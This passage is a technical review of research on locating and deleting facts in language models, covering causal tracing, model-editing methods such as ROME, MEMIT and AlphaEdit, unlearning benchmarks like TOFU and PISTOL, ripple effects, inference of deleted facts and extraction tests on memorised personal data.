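The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, probably mainly because edits at the last layer do badly. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every other layer tested, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The scores on rewordings are more informative because they vary much more within each layer. For those scores, the choice of layer explained 27.9 per cent of the variance, and tracing added only another 2.4 points. The near-perfect success of the edits therefore can't be the whole reason tracing predicts so little.

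Hase and colleagues also tested erasing facts, because knowing where a fact is stored might matter more for erasing it than for inserting a false answer. They lowered the probability of the true answer for 489 facts, using ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Tracing explained an additional 0 to 0.3 percentage points of the variance on the edited prompts, and at most 0.5 on rewordings.

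Across all tasks and methods, tracing added at most 3.2 points on edited prompts. This result came from fine-tuning five layers on Fact Forcing, an artificial task in which the model has to give the correct answer even though noise hides the subject. The task has little practical use and copies the conditions of causal tracing, so 3.2 points is a best case for tracing. Tracing added roughly a tenth as much for deletion.

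Tracing did no better on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where it added 0.2 points for ROME. The result is therefore probably not due only to most facts being spread so widely that every edit hits part of them. It also held for GPT-2 XL, for the ZsRE questions, and for a locating method that sets internal states to zero instead of restoring them.

### Why the best place to edit can be somewhere else

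An edit can succeed by giving the new answer a higher score, without changing the layers that store the old fact. Suppose that after "Lake Orven lies in", layers 16 to 18 each add two points to the score for "Norway", and no layer adds any to the score for "Sweden". Tracing would correctly highlight those three layers. But an editor could change layer 6, which never stored the fact, so that it adds seven points to "Sweden". The model would then answer "Sweden", by seven points to six.

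Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They admit that this leaves a puzzle, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers usually damages a model badly. The addition in the Lake Orven example also leaves out how later layers respond to the change.

Overriding a stored fact without erasing it is good enough for correction, but for deletion it only suppresses the fact. Hase and colleagues measured edits only by output probabilities. Their results are strong evidence that tracing where a particular fact is stored is a poor guide to suppressing it, but they don't show whether location matters for removing it.

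Tracing seems somewhat useful when averaged over many facts. ROME works better at the last token of the subject's name than at other positions, as tracing suggested. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in blanks using the words on both sides. Tracing and direct trials of edits both pointed to early-to-middle feed-forward blocks at that same token. *Moir* (2026), which introduces an editing method, uses tracing to choose six adjacent layers for each model. Recall was most concentrated in Qwen3 and most spread out in OLMo2. But these choices are made for a whole model, while the negative result of Hase and colleagues is about choosing a layer for each fact.

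### Whether the locating method is at fault

A weak correlation could also mean that tracing is bad at finding facts. *KLoB* (Ju, Ma and colleagues, 2023) proposes a benchmark for checking this without editing anything. It sets three conditions for a good locating method. Different wordings of one fact should lead to the same parameters. A fact should share more parameters with a chain of reasoning that includes it than with unrelated facts. Finally, strings of random words should produce flatter scores than real statements.

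The benchmark has 13,675 examples for the first condition, each with three wordings, 9,548 for the second and 25,470 for the third. Overlap between the selected parameters is not enough by itself, because a method that picked nearly the same parameters for every fact would look very consistent. Ju and colleagues therefore use

$$\text{relative similarity} = \max\left(\frac{S_{\text{same}} - S_{\text{all}}}{1 - S_{\text{all}}},\ 0\right)$$

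where $S_{\text{same}}$ is the overlap between wordings of one fact and $S_{\text{all}}$ is the overlap with the whole set of examples. Overlaps of 60 and 50 per cent would give a score of only 0.2. Ju and colleagues published the tests without scores for any locating method, so the benchmark defines reliability without showing who achieves it.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such edits, includes a small demonstration suggesting that causal tracing may struggle with the first condition. Tracing three prompts about the Eiffel Tower, all answered with "Paris", led to layers 16, 12 and 20, so it didn't give an editor a single layer to change. This is only one example, and the third prompt called the tower an "iconic structure", which isn't quite the same as stating its location.

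### Unlearning from a known location

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) removed this uncertainty in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by deciding in advance where the model would store the facts. They used Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), OLMo 2 (7 billion) and TOFU's 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The forget set was 10 per cent of those questions and answers.

Lee and colleagues follow earlier work in treating individual columns of the second feed-forward matrix, $W$, as the places that hold facts. The block's output is a sum of these columns, each multiplied by one entry of the key. The researchers first tested Activations, MemFlex and WAGLE, three existing methods for locating knowledge. For each method, they applied NPO to the 10% of columns it ranked highest and compared the result with NPO on a random 10%.

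Unlearning trades retention for forgetting, so a method can look good simply because it was stopped at a convenient point. Lee and colleagues therefore measured the area under the curve of forgetting against retention over the whole process. On OLMo 2, random columns scored 0.582 and the best located columns 0.542. On Llama 3.1 they nearly tied, at 0.529 and 0.525. Random columns also scored higher on a second measure, forgetting at the point where the model has lost 5 per cent of its general usefulness. One reservation is that Lee and colleagues had to adapt MemFlex and WAGLE, which originally select small added modules and individual weights, respectively.

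The main experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the whole model on the retain set. The result is the reference, a model that has never seen the forget set.
2. Pick a random 10 per cent of the columns and train the forget set into those columns only.
3. Unlearn the forget set by changing either those same columns or an equally large random set taken from the rest of the model.

The first option in step 3 simulates a perfect locating method. Lee and colleagues ran both options with four unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU, on both models and with five random seeds. The true location scored better in nine of the 16 comparisons and the random one in seven. No difference was statistically significant (all p-values were above 0.3). With NPO on Llama 3.1, for example, the area was 0.619 for the true columns and 0.625 for the random ones.

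The unlearning methods adjust weights only to change the final output, which may have been too indirect. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained Llama 3.1 to reproduce the reference model's feed-forward outputs at every layer. Changing the random columns achieved this about as well as changing the true ones, probably because many columns are active on the same text, so changing some can cancel what others contribute. Lee and colleagues conclude that the parameters that must be changed for effective unlearning are not strictly determined.

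Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, using invented facts that they wrote into known sets of weights. A locating score ranked the true site above a wrong one about 98 per cent of the time. But knowing the site identified the better intervention for only 17 of 36 facts, while training a LoRA, a pair of small matrices added to the existing weights, gave the better outcome for 35. As in the regressions of Hase and colleagues, making one good general choice worked better than matching the intervention to each fact.

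The best place to intervene also depends on how one intervenes. When Qian and colleagues selected equally large sets of weights for NPO and for a simplified version of it, each set shared only about a quarter of its members with the other. Their own method ignores storage and scores a group of weights by what changing it should do:

$$s = \frac{e_F - \max(e_R, e_P, 0)}{|e_N| + \epsilon}$$

Here $e_F$ is the forgetting that a small update to the group should produce, and $e_R$ and $e_P$ are the expected damage to the retain set and to other protected behaviour. The denominator lowers the score of groups whose update would also disturb neutral text, and its small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Combined with an optional revision of the choice of groups late in training, this score beat three other selection methods for each version of NPO on LACUNA's test. With gradient difference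 the results were mixed, and several of the other methods did better.

### Looking up a fact and reading it out

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, accept that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but attribute this to its ranking of components by their effect on the output. Attribution patching, a faster approximation of tracing, ranks them the same way. A model seems to recall a fact in two stages. Early feed-forward layers add the property to the model's representation of the subject, and later components extract it and put it in the form the prompt requires. Guo and colleagues expected output-based methods to favour the later components, where an edit would leave the fact available for extraction in another form.

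They tested this on Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, using facts about which sport 1,567 athletes play and facts from CounterFact. To find the lookup layers for the sports facts, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the running state. The probes' accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma 7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so they first found the components that act directly on the answer, then the feed-forward blocks that feed most strongly into those components.

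They then fine-tuned only the chosen components. The lookup, output-based and random selections all had the same number of parameters, while other baselines trained all feed-forward blocks or the whole model. In one task, the model had to forget every basketball player's sport. The table shows how often it still gave the correct sport, first with the training prompt and then in a four-option multiple-choice question, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

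| Components trained | Training prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All feed-forward blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The attribution patching edit would pass any test that used only the training prompt, but the model still answered three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The lookup edit did much better, though its lead over training the whole model was modest. Editing a random selection of components hardly worked, which seems to contradict Lee and colleagues. However, the selection could include attention components, and the edit used a learning rate that Guo and colleagues had tuned for causal tracing, so it was not a very strong baseline.

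On CounterFact, where the task was to replace 16 or 64 facts with false ones, the lookup edit carried over to multiple-choice questions better than edits to any other selection. It also generally did best on rewordings and did less damage to neighbouring facts. In a separate experiment, the researchers switched weights off instead of retraining them, and compared selections with equal numbers of weights. The lookup selection kept its advantage on multiple choice, but there were no significant differences between selections on rewordings or neighbouring facts.

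For the relearning test, Guo and colleagues edited models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with the wrong sport. They then retrained each edited model on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. As much as 63 per cent of the forgotten information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after lookup edits.

That large gap is between the lookup edit and the weakest alternatives. The researchers describe training the whole model, all feed-forward blocks or random components as "competitive" with the lookup edit. The result also rests on sports facts alone. On CounterFact, no edited model relearned more than 7 per cent, so the test could not distinguish between the methods. When the edit had to change the sport of all basketball players at once, every version relearned everything, because half of the players were enough to reveal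 the pattern.

After output-based edits, probes could still recover the original sport from the early layers, almost perfectly in some cases, but after lookup edits they mostly could not. This is good evidence that the output-based edits only suppressed the fact. It is weaker evidence that the lookup method is better, because the researchers had used the same kind of probe to choose which layers to edit. On Gemma 2 9B, training the whole model did about as well as the lookup method.

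### Whether the findings conflict

The experiments use "located" for different things and judge success differently.

| Experiment | The located site is | Judged by | Did the site help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | where restoring a clean state brings the answer back | output probabilities | Hardly |
| Lee and colleagues | the columns that learned the facts | forgetting against retention | No |
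| Guo and colleagues | where the subject's state gains the property | other question formats, relearning, probes | Yes, mainly compared with output-based sites |
| *LACUNA* | the individual weights that learned the data | attempts to make the data resurface | Yes, compared with existing methods |

Hase et al. and Guo et al. agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that causal tracing is a poor way to choose what to edit, and Guo et al. offer a plausible reason. The positive result in Guo et al. involves a different part of the model and harder tests.

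The results of Lee and colleagues are in tension with those of *LACUNA*, even though both studies trained information into known parameters and then tried to unlearn it there. *LACUNA* trained invented personal details into scattered individual weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, mixing the details with ordinary text. Existing unlearning methods seemed to work when judged by the models' outputs, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and the details resurfaced under attack. A simple gradient-based method that changed only the weights holding the details resisted such attacks much better.

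Both results can be true if changes to many different sets of weights can suppress an answer, while only changes to the weights where the fact was stored prevent further training from restoring it. However, the studies differ in what they compare as well as in their tests. Lee and colleagues kept the unlearning method fixed and varied only the region, whereas *LACUNA*'s main comparison is between a method given the right weights and methods that have to find them. The cleanest check would be to repeat Lee and colleagues' comparison of the true region with a random one, then retrain both models on part of the forget set. For now, it seems reasonable to treat location as unimportant for suppression and possibly important for removal.

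In both designs, the experimenters created a compact location for the facts by freezing or masking the other weights, so neither design shows that facts learned in ordinary pretraining have one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not hold for models trained with every parameter free to change.

### Facts, strings, domains and passages

Nearly all of this evidence concerns short facts. Hase and colleagues warn that other forms of knowledge may behave differently, and *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) makes the same point about editing research in general. Researchers favour subject–relation–object facts because these are the easiest to work with, so the patterns they find could be specific to such facts.

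Causal tracing needs a subject to corrupt and an answer to measure. For Marta Kellner's phone number, one could add noise to her name and trace the first digit, but the trace for later digits may point to something other than her name. *LACUNA* uses phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, but the researchers chose which weights would store them, so it can't show where a model would have stored them on its own.

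For hazardous knowledge, the evidence is mostly about damage to a model's other abilities. *CLUE* (2025) reports that localised methods, including MEMIT, preserved more of those abilities than fine-tuning methods did when removing material covered by WMDP. The benefit could come from finding the right weights or just from changing fewer of them, so random regions of equal size are a useful control. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) hypothesises that locating weights works better than choosing them at random in unlearning because unlearning tasks, including WMDP's biology questions, depend mainly on feed-forward layers. That may hold for questions with short factual answers, but it is less informative about the ability to plan and carry out the steps for making veridin.

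A page of *The Ferryman's Ledger* has no single subject whose name could be corrupted for causal tracing, and each word would need its own trace. Even knowing exactly how GPT-J recalls the location of the Space Needle would give an editor little idea of where to start removing the page.

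## Question-answering tests on encyclopaedic and invented facts

The simplest way to test a deletion is to ask the model questions. Researchers take a model that can answer a list of factual questions, delete some of the answers from it and ask all the questions again. They want a low score on the questions whose answers they deleted (the forget set) and a high score on the rest (the retain set). This tests only whether the model meets the output standard.

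ROUGE-1 recall, a common measure for scoring the answers, can rate a reply that omits a fact above one that states it. It is the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. If the correct answer is "Lake Orven lies in Norway", a model that replies "Norway" scores 0.2, while one that replies "I don't know which country Lake Orven lies in" scores 0.8. The measure works better if the correct answer consists only of the word that the edit should remove.

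### Invented authors and invented contracts

Nobody knows exactly which training documents taught a model a real fact. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using invented facts. Its dataset has 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. GPT-4 wrote the biographies around attributes that the researchers supplied, such as a birthplace, a genre and the parents' professions. In a first attempt without these attributes, GPT-4 gave most authors a birth year in the 1970s and often used words like "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles.

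An experimenter fine-tunes a model on the whole dataset, then tries to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The experimenter compares the result with a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Maini and colleagues meant this setup to imitate removing a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article.

TOFU's questions cover the authors to be forgotten, the other invented authors, real authors and general world facts. Scores on the last three groups combine into a single number, model utility. For the forget set, the benchmark compares how probable the model finds right and wrong answers. Let $\tilde{a}$ be a rewording of the correct answer to question $q$, and let $A$ be a set of five false answers in the same style. The truth ratio is

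$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat{a} \in A} P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

where the exponents correct for the length of the answers. If the false answers average 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, and the model evidently knows the fact. A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with their distribution in the reference model. The resulting p-value is called forget quality. A value below 0.05 means that the two models are distinguishable. A value above 0.05 counts as a pass, although failing to find a difference is weaker than showing that there is none.

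None of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tried made models forget effectively. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

*How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (2024) introduced PISTOL, which uses invented contracts. Its designers create a network of contracting parties, fill in names, addresses and other details at random, and keep the answers short. The sample dataset has 20 contracts with 20 questions each. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) notes that because the details are random, pretraining cannot help a model answer the questions.

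The network lets researchers test whether connected facts are harder to remove, and they seem to be. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found that contracts between parties A and B were harder to unlearn than those between A and C, because the first link connects a larger set of parties. The original PISTOL paper had found the same. The later paper also found that, after standard unlearning, models were worse at answering a question about the deleted material even when the prompt contained the correct information. Ordinary question-answering tests miss this side effect.

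### Five editing methods against four unlearning methods

Li and colleagues made the broadest of these comparisons, published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. They tested ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, GRACE and WISE against four unlearning methods, namely gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and direct preference optimisation (DPO). KL minimisation combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. The version of DPO they used trains the model to answer "I don't know" to forget-set questions and continues ordinary training on the retain set.

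To test pretrained knowledge, the researchers took TOFU's 217 questions about real authors and the wider world and tried to delete the answers to 40 of them. To test fine-tuned knowledge, they taught the models all 400 PISTOL answers and tried to delete 20. Before deletion, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had ROUGE-1 scores of 0.82 on the real-world questions and 1.00 on PISTOL's contract questions. The table shows its scores after deletion.

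| Method | Real facts, forget set | Real facts, retain set | Contracts, forget set | Contracts, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| KL minimisation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
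| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

AlphaEdit removed the real-world answers almost completely and left most of the other answers in place. On the contracts, it removed the forget set just as thoroughly, but its score on the retained contracts fell to 0.25. DPO did poorly on real facts but had the best overall result on contracts. ROME and MEMIT scored close to zero everywhere, which means they broke the model.

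Li and colleagues concluded that editing seems to work better on pretrained knowledge, and basic unlearning methods on fine-tuned knowledge. Whether editing does better on pretrained knowledge depends on the model. Their combined score is 1 minus the forget-set score plus the retain-set score, so 2 is ideal and a useless model gets about 1. On real facts, AlphaEdit scores highest on Llama 2, with 1.61. On Mistral, another 7-billion-parameter model, gradient difference gets 1.52, AlphaEdit 1.40 and WISE only 1.08. On the newer Llama 3.1, both editing methods beat gradient difference and DPO, but AlphaEdit left the forget-set score at 0.52, so the model still revealed much of the information it was meant to forget.

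The size of the forget set also affects the ranking. When the researchers deleted somewhat more than 40 real-world facts from Llama 2, gradient difference overtook AlphaEdit, but with 80 facts AlphaEdit was narrowly ahead again. The researchers acknowledge that gradient difference has an advantage because it trains on retained examples, which the editing methods do not use.

The evidence for the second half of the claim is more consistent. AlphaEdit damaged both models' knowledge of the retained contracts, leaving a score of 0.12 on Mistral, while gradient difference kept the score at about 0.8 on both.

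### Whether pretraining explains the difference

Li and colleagues suggest that the contrast "might be owing to" different knowledge mechanisms in pretraining and fine-tuning, and add that researchers designed editing for pretrained knowledge. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. Besides how the model learned the facts, the two datasets differ in subject matter, in the number of deletions (40 of 217 versus 20 of 400) and in how well the model knew the answers beforehand. To isolate the effect of how the model learns facts, an experimenter would have to teach it the same facts both ways and delete them under the same conditions.

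Another possible explanation is how AlphaEdit protects retained facts. Its projection preserves the outputs for a sample of keys, presumably from general text, as in ROME. A famous author's name may well produce a key close to one in that sample, but an invented company's name is less likely to. The 400 contract questions also closely resemble one another, so an edit to one could easily affect the others.

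One of Li and colleagues' additional experiments fits this explanation, at least on Llama 2. When they used AlphaEdit to delete 40 contract answers instead of 20, the score on the remaining contracts fell to 0.01, but the real-world questions still scored 0.73, so the damage was largely confined to the invented material. On Mistral, the real-world score fell too, to 0.02, so the whole model had failed. The results are also harder to interpret because limited computing resources led the researchers to estimate the key statistics for MEMIT and AlphaEdit from only 1,000 text samples, whereas an earlier experiment with GPT-J used 100,000. A poor estimate could weaken the protection for any fact, invented or real.

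### Rewordings

The deletions worked less well on reworded questions than on the original ones. When GPT-4 reworded the questions about the 40 real-world facts, the forget-set score on Llama 2 rose from 0.08 to 0.14 for AlphaEdit, from 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE, from 0.30 to 0.42 for gradient difference and from 0.36 to 0.52 for DPO. AlphaEdit's small increase is encouraging, but paraphrasing a question is the mildest way to try to recover a deleted answer.

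In the same test on the contracts, GRACE had no effect on the 40 target answers in Llama 2. The model still scored 1.00 on the original questions, but it scored 0.22 on reworded ones, most likely because fine-tuning had taught it to answer those exact questions and little more. A low score on rewordings of fine-tuned facts may therefore reflect narrow learning instead of successful deletion. The real-world facts didn't show this problem, as GRACE's score rose from 0.65 to 0.80 on rewordings, close to the model's original level.

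The wording of the refusal can also affect the score. With 20 real-world facts to delete, custom refusals that named the subject of each question raised WISE's forget-set score from 0.26 to 0.46. WISE may have deleted less, or the longer refusals may have shared more words with the correct answers. ROUGE can't replace human judgment here. Human judges found that the custom refusals fitted the questions better, but they rated WISE's answers as slightly less trustworthy than before.

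### The number of edits

ROME and MEMIT probably failed in the main comparison because 40 deletions, or even 20, were too many separate edits. Li and colleagues tried to fix this with query merging, which combines several questions into one edit. They tested it on 80 real-world facts in Llama 2.

| Questions per edit | ROME, forget set | ROME, retain set | MEMIT, forget set | MEMIT, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
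| 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

With five questions per edit, 16 edits were enough, and both methods performed about as well as AlphaEdit. With ten, the model still gave most of the answers the edits were meant to remove, presumably because a longer combined question is harder to link to a refusal. Li and colleagues reported this remedy only for real-world facts, so it is unclear whether it would make ROME work on the contracts.

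*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared editing and unlearning over a sequence of changes, using AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning in its main experiments. After the first edit, the model correctly answered 55.0 per cent of the questions about that fact, and after four more edits it still answered 53.5 per cent correctly. With unlearning, accuracy on the first fact fell from 54.2 to 27.2 per cent over the same number of steps, which is close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions.

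These figures don't show that unlearning deletes more or less than editing. Luo and colleagues set up both procedures to redirect the model to a new answer, so the accuracy figures presumably measure whether the new answer survives. A drop to near chance could mean that the old answer came back or that the model lost both. Five changes is also a short sequence compared with the 400 in a standard TOFU test.

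### Forget quality and a broken model

In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) tested ROME, WISE and IKE on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using TOFU's largest forget set, which covers 20 authors. IKE leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts examples of the edit in the prompt. Each method had three possible targets: the word "dummy", a false answer, or an "avoidant" reply that declined to answer and mentioned a different author.

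ROME with the "dummy" target passed the forgetting test, with a p-value of 0.121, but its model utility was 0.153, compared with 0.614 for the reference model that had never learned the 20 authors. ROUGE on the other invented authors fell to 0.09, compared with 0.98 for the reference model. In Hossain and Kagal's example, the edited model answers a question about a writer's genre by repeating "dummy" over and over.

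A retrained model would not behave like that, yet the forgetting test found no significant difference between the two. The test uses only the relative probabilities of right and wrong answers, and a badly damaged model can happen to have similar ratios to one that never learned the facts. With the false and avoidant targets, models edited with ROME produced gibberish and often gave no answer, so the researchers couldn't calculate their utility.

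A model can also fail the forgetting test without remembering the facts. Gradient difference reduced the ROUGE score on the forgotten authors to 0.002 but failed with a p-value of about $10^{-25}$. The reference model scores 0.41 on the same questions, so gradient difference had pushed the score far below what ordinary ignorance would produce. The same method looks respectable in Li and colleagues' tests, where a lower forget-set score is always better.

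IKE with false answers had the best balance, with a p-value of 0.249 and a utility of 0.473. But a user with access to the model could leave out IKE's instructions, so the method clearly suppresses facts rather than removing them.

### Two results for WISE

With the "dummy" target, WISE left the model's utility at 0.610, almost the same as the reference model's, but removed practically none of the information in the forget set, where the ROUGE score was still 0.965. Hossain and Kagal explain that the model in their setup generated text without using WISE's side memory, so the edits did not affect its answers.

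Li and colleagues got very different results when they used WISE on Llama 2 with the same software toolkit, EasyEdit. Their forget-set scores on Llama 2 were 0.28 for real facts and 0.68 for contracts. On Mistral, both scores were 0.05. At least some of their edits must have affected the generated answers.

The scoring procedure can also make a failed deletion look successful. In Hossain and Kagal's experiment, WISE with avoidant targets scored 0.88 on EasyEdit's own measure of whether an edit worked on the edited prompts, even though none of the edits appeared when the model wrote an answer.

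The results for WISE provide little evidence about how the kind of information affects deletion, and a good deal about the software. WISE scored 0.28 on Li and colleagues' real-world facts and 0.965 on Hossain and Kagal's invented authors. This difference doesn't show that WISE can delete pretrained facts but not fine-tuned ones, because an unedited part of the model produced the answers in the second experiment. Li and colleagues' own scores differ between real facts and contracts on Llama 2 but are identical on Mistral.

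### Consequences that an edit leaves unchanged

All the tests above treat each fact as a separate item. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, studied how editing one fact affects others that depend on it. If an edit changes Lionel Messi's football team, his league and country of residence may have to change too, but his mother's name should not.

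The RippleEdits benchmark contains about 5,000 edits, with questions about the consequences of each. Some questions test logical implications, such as the fact that if one person is another's sibling, the reverse is also true. Others require two steps, such as naming the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records after an edit to Prince's siblings. The benchmark also tests whether an edit still holds when the person is referred to by another name, and whether other facts about that person remain unchanged.

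Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the target fact effectively but often failed to update the facts that follow from it. Larger models handled these consequences better, and edits to well-known subjects caused more logical errors. Giving the model the new fact in its prompt worked better than changing its weights, but was still far from perfect. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that results generally worsen as questions require more intermediate steps, and *ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical generalisation as the hardest category.

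An edit that corrects a fact but leaves its consequences unchanged makes the model inconsistent. Unchanged consequences can also reveal a fact that an edit was meant to delete. For example, a model may generate a refusal when asked which country Lake Orven is in, then generate text saying that people on its shores vote in Norwegian elections.

An edit can also alter related facts that should stay the same. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, changing the model's date for the discovery of the DNA double helix from 1953 to 1955 also changed its date for a discovery about RNA. They classified failures in open-ended answers and found this kind of spillover in 35 per cent of cases after editing and 15 per cent after unlearning. Forgetting was incomplete in 20 per cent of cases after editing and 35 per cent after unlearning.

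Luo and colleagues see the same asymmetry in their multiple-choice tests, but it comes partly from how they measure it. They use the share of wrong answers to multi-step questions as an indication that editing spreads too far, and the share of correct answers as an indication that unlearning does not spread far enough. If both methods left accuracy at 40 per cent, editing would appear to over-spread by 60 per cent and unlearning to under-spread by 40 per cent. The classified failures are better evidence, although they rely on an AI model's judgement.

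### Inferring a deleted fact from those that remain

A deletion can be incomplete even if no trace of the fact itself remains, because the fact can sometimes still be inferred from other facts. Suppose the model no longer associates Lake Orven with Norway, but its answers still place the lake in the municipality of Skarvik and Skarvik in Norway. A user can combine those answers to work out which country the lake is in. The model might do the same if prompted to reason step by step.

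Removing the link between Lake Orven and Skarvik would prevent this inference, but the model may be able to infer the target fact in other ways. If it has also learned that the river Tessa rises in the lake and flows entirely within Norway, the editor has to remove one of those facts as well. To make the target fact impossible to infer, an editor must remove at least one fact from every set of facts that implies it. Somebody may want to keep any of these facts, and each may itself follow from others. Complete deletion and perfect locality are therefore incompatible whenever the retain set implies something in the forget set.

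Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turned this idea into a test. They define a fact $e$ as unlearned if

$$f(G, e) \leq \gamma$$

where $G$ is the network of facts the model still holds, $f$ measures how strongly that network supports $e$, and $\gamma$ is the most support one is willing to tolerate. Since nobody can list everything a model knows, they approximate $G$ with chains of up to three facts. They take candidates from YAGO3-10, a large database of facts from Wikipedia and similar sources, and ask the model whether each is true. They keep the ones it affirms with enough confidence. A stronger model, o4-mini, then rates from 0 to 5 how easily someone could infer the deleted fact from this material alone. On 50 test cases, its ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students.

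The researchers tried five gradient-based unlearning methods on 200 facts from each of two models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). They measured success as the relative fall in the rating, so a drop from 5 to 4 counts as 0.2. In most cases, success was at least 20 per cent lower when they took supporting facts into account than when they tested the deleted fact alone. In more than half of cases, it was over 30 per cent lower.

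In one case, the model had apparently lost the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But its answers still indicated that the firm was known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned Brookfield Place. These two facts allow a good guess at who designed the building, though they don't prove it. Wei and colleagues found that even facts the model held with low confidence could support such guesses.

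The methods that blocked inference best usually did a lot of damage. One version of NegGrad+, which works much like gradient difference, scored 0.90 for blocking inference on Llama 3 even with supporting facts included, but only 17.5 per cent of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. NPO scored 0.59 and left 94 per cent of those answers unchanged, but the measure of damage excludes the original supporting facts, of which only 6 per cent survived. Wei and colleagues didn't test editing methods, but a localised edit that protects neighbouring facts more carefully would also tend to preserve the facts that allow someone to infer the deleted one.

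A well-known fact can follow from many others that the model learned in pretraining. Most of what a model knows about an invented author in TOFU comes from 20 questions, and the standard task deletes all 20 together. If encyclopaedic and invented facts differ in how well they stay deleted, part of the difference could come from how many related facts the model still knows.

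## Extraction tests on personal data

Tests on personal data focus on the exact string because a phone number, unlike a lake's location, can rarely be inferred from other facts. Researchers find strings that a model reproduces when prompted with text from its training data, edit the model, then repeat the prompts and check how highly each string still ranks. The ranking matters because an attacker can sample many answers. If the correct next digit has only dropped from first place to second, a few attempts may still produce the whole number.

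### Finding strings that a model has memorised

Language models do not memorise most personal strings in their training data. Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (*REVS*, 2024) took 15,000 sentences from the Pile, a public training corpus, whose endings another model could reproduce. They used a detection tool to find the personal strings and gave Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) the text that came before each one. Llama 3 reproduced 205 of 1,631 email addresses exactly, but none of 357 phone numbers. An edit that changed nothing would therefore have scored perfectly on a test of deleting those phone numbers.

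The researchers also collected 203 long web addresses (URLs) that Llama 3 had memorised and 288 email addresses that GPT-J had memorised. To include numbers, they made up 40 US social security numbers, placed each in five sentences about matters such as tax or medical care, and fine-tuned both models until they had memorised them. They then deleted half the numbers and used the other half as the retain set.

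### How REVS demotes a string

REVS, short for rank editing in the vocabulary space, works on one token at a time. Anyone who wants a whole string has to get every token right, so REVS targets only the two rarest. In the invented address "lewis.david@email.com", these are "wis" and "avid". For each target token $t$, the method has four steps:

1. Feed the model the text that precedes the string. At each layer, apply the output matrix $U$ to the feed-forward block's output, as the logit lens does with the running state, and select the layers where $t$ ranks high.
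2. In each selected layer, take the neurons that the prompt activates most strongly (1,000 of them in Llama 3). A neuron here is a column of the second feed-forward matrix. Among these, start with the neurons that promote $t$ most when $U$ is applied to the column alone.
3. Convert the chosen column $n$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary, $v = Un$. Replace the score of $t$ with a low value $\ell$, and convert the result back into a column with the pseudoinverse $U^\dagger$.
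4. Repeat step 3, adjusting $\ell$, until $t$ ranks around 105,000th of 128,256 tokens in that column. Then edit further neurons until $t$ has fallen to roughly 750th in the layer's output, or until the edit reaches its limit on neurons.

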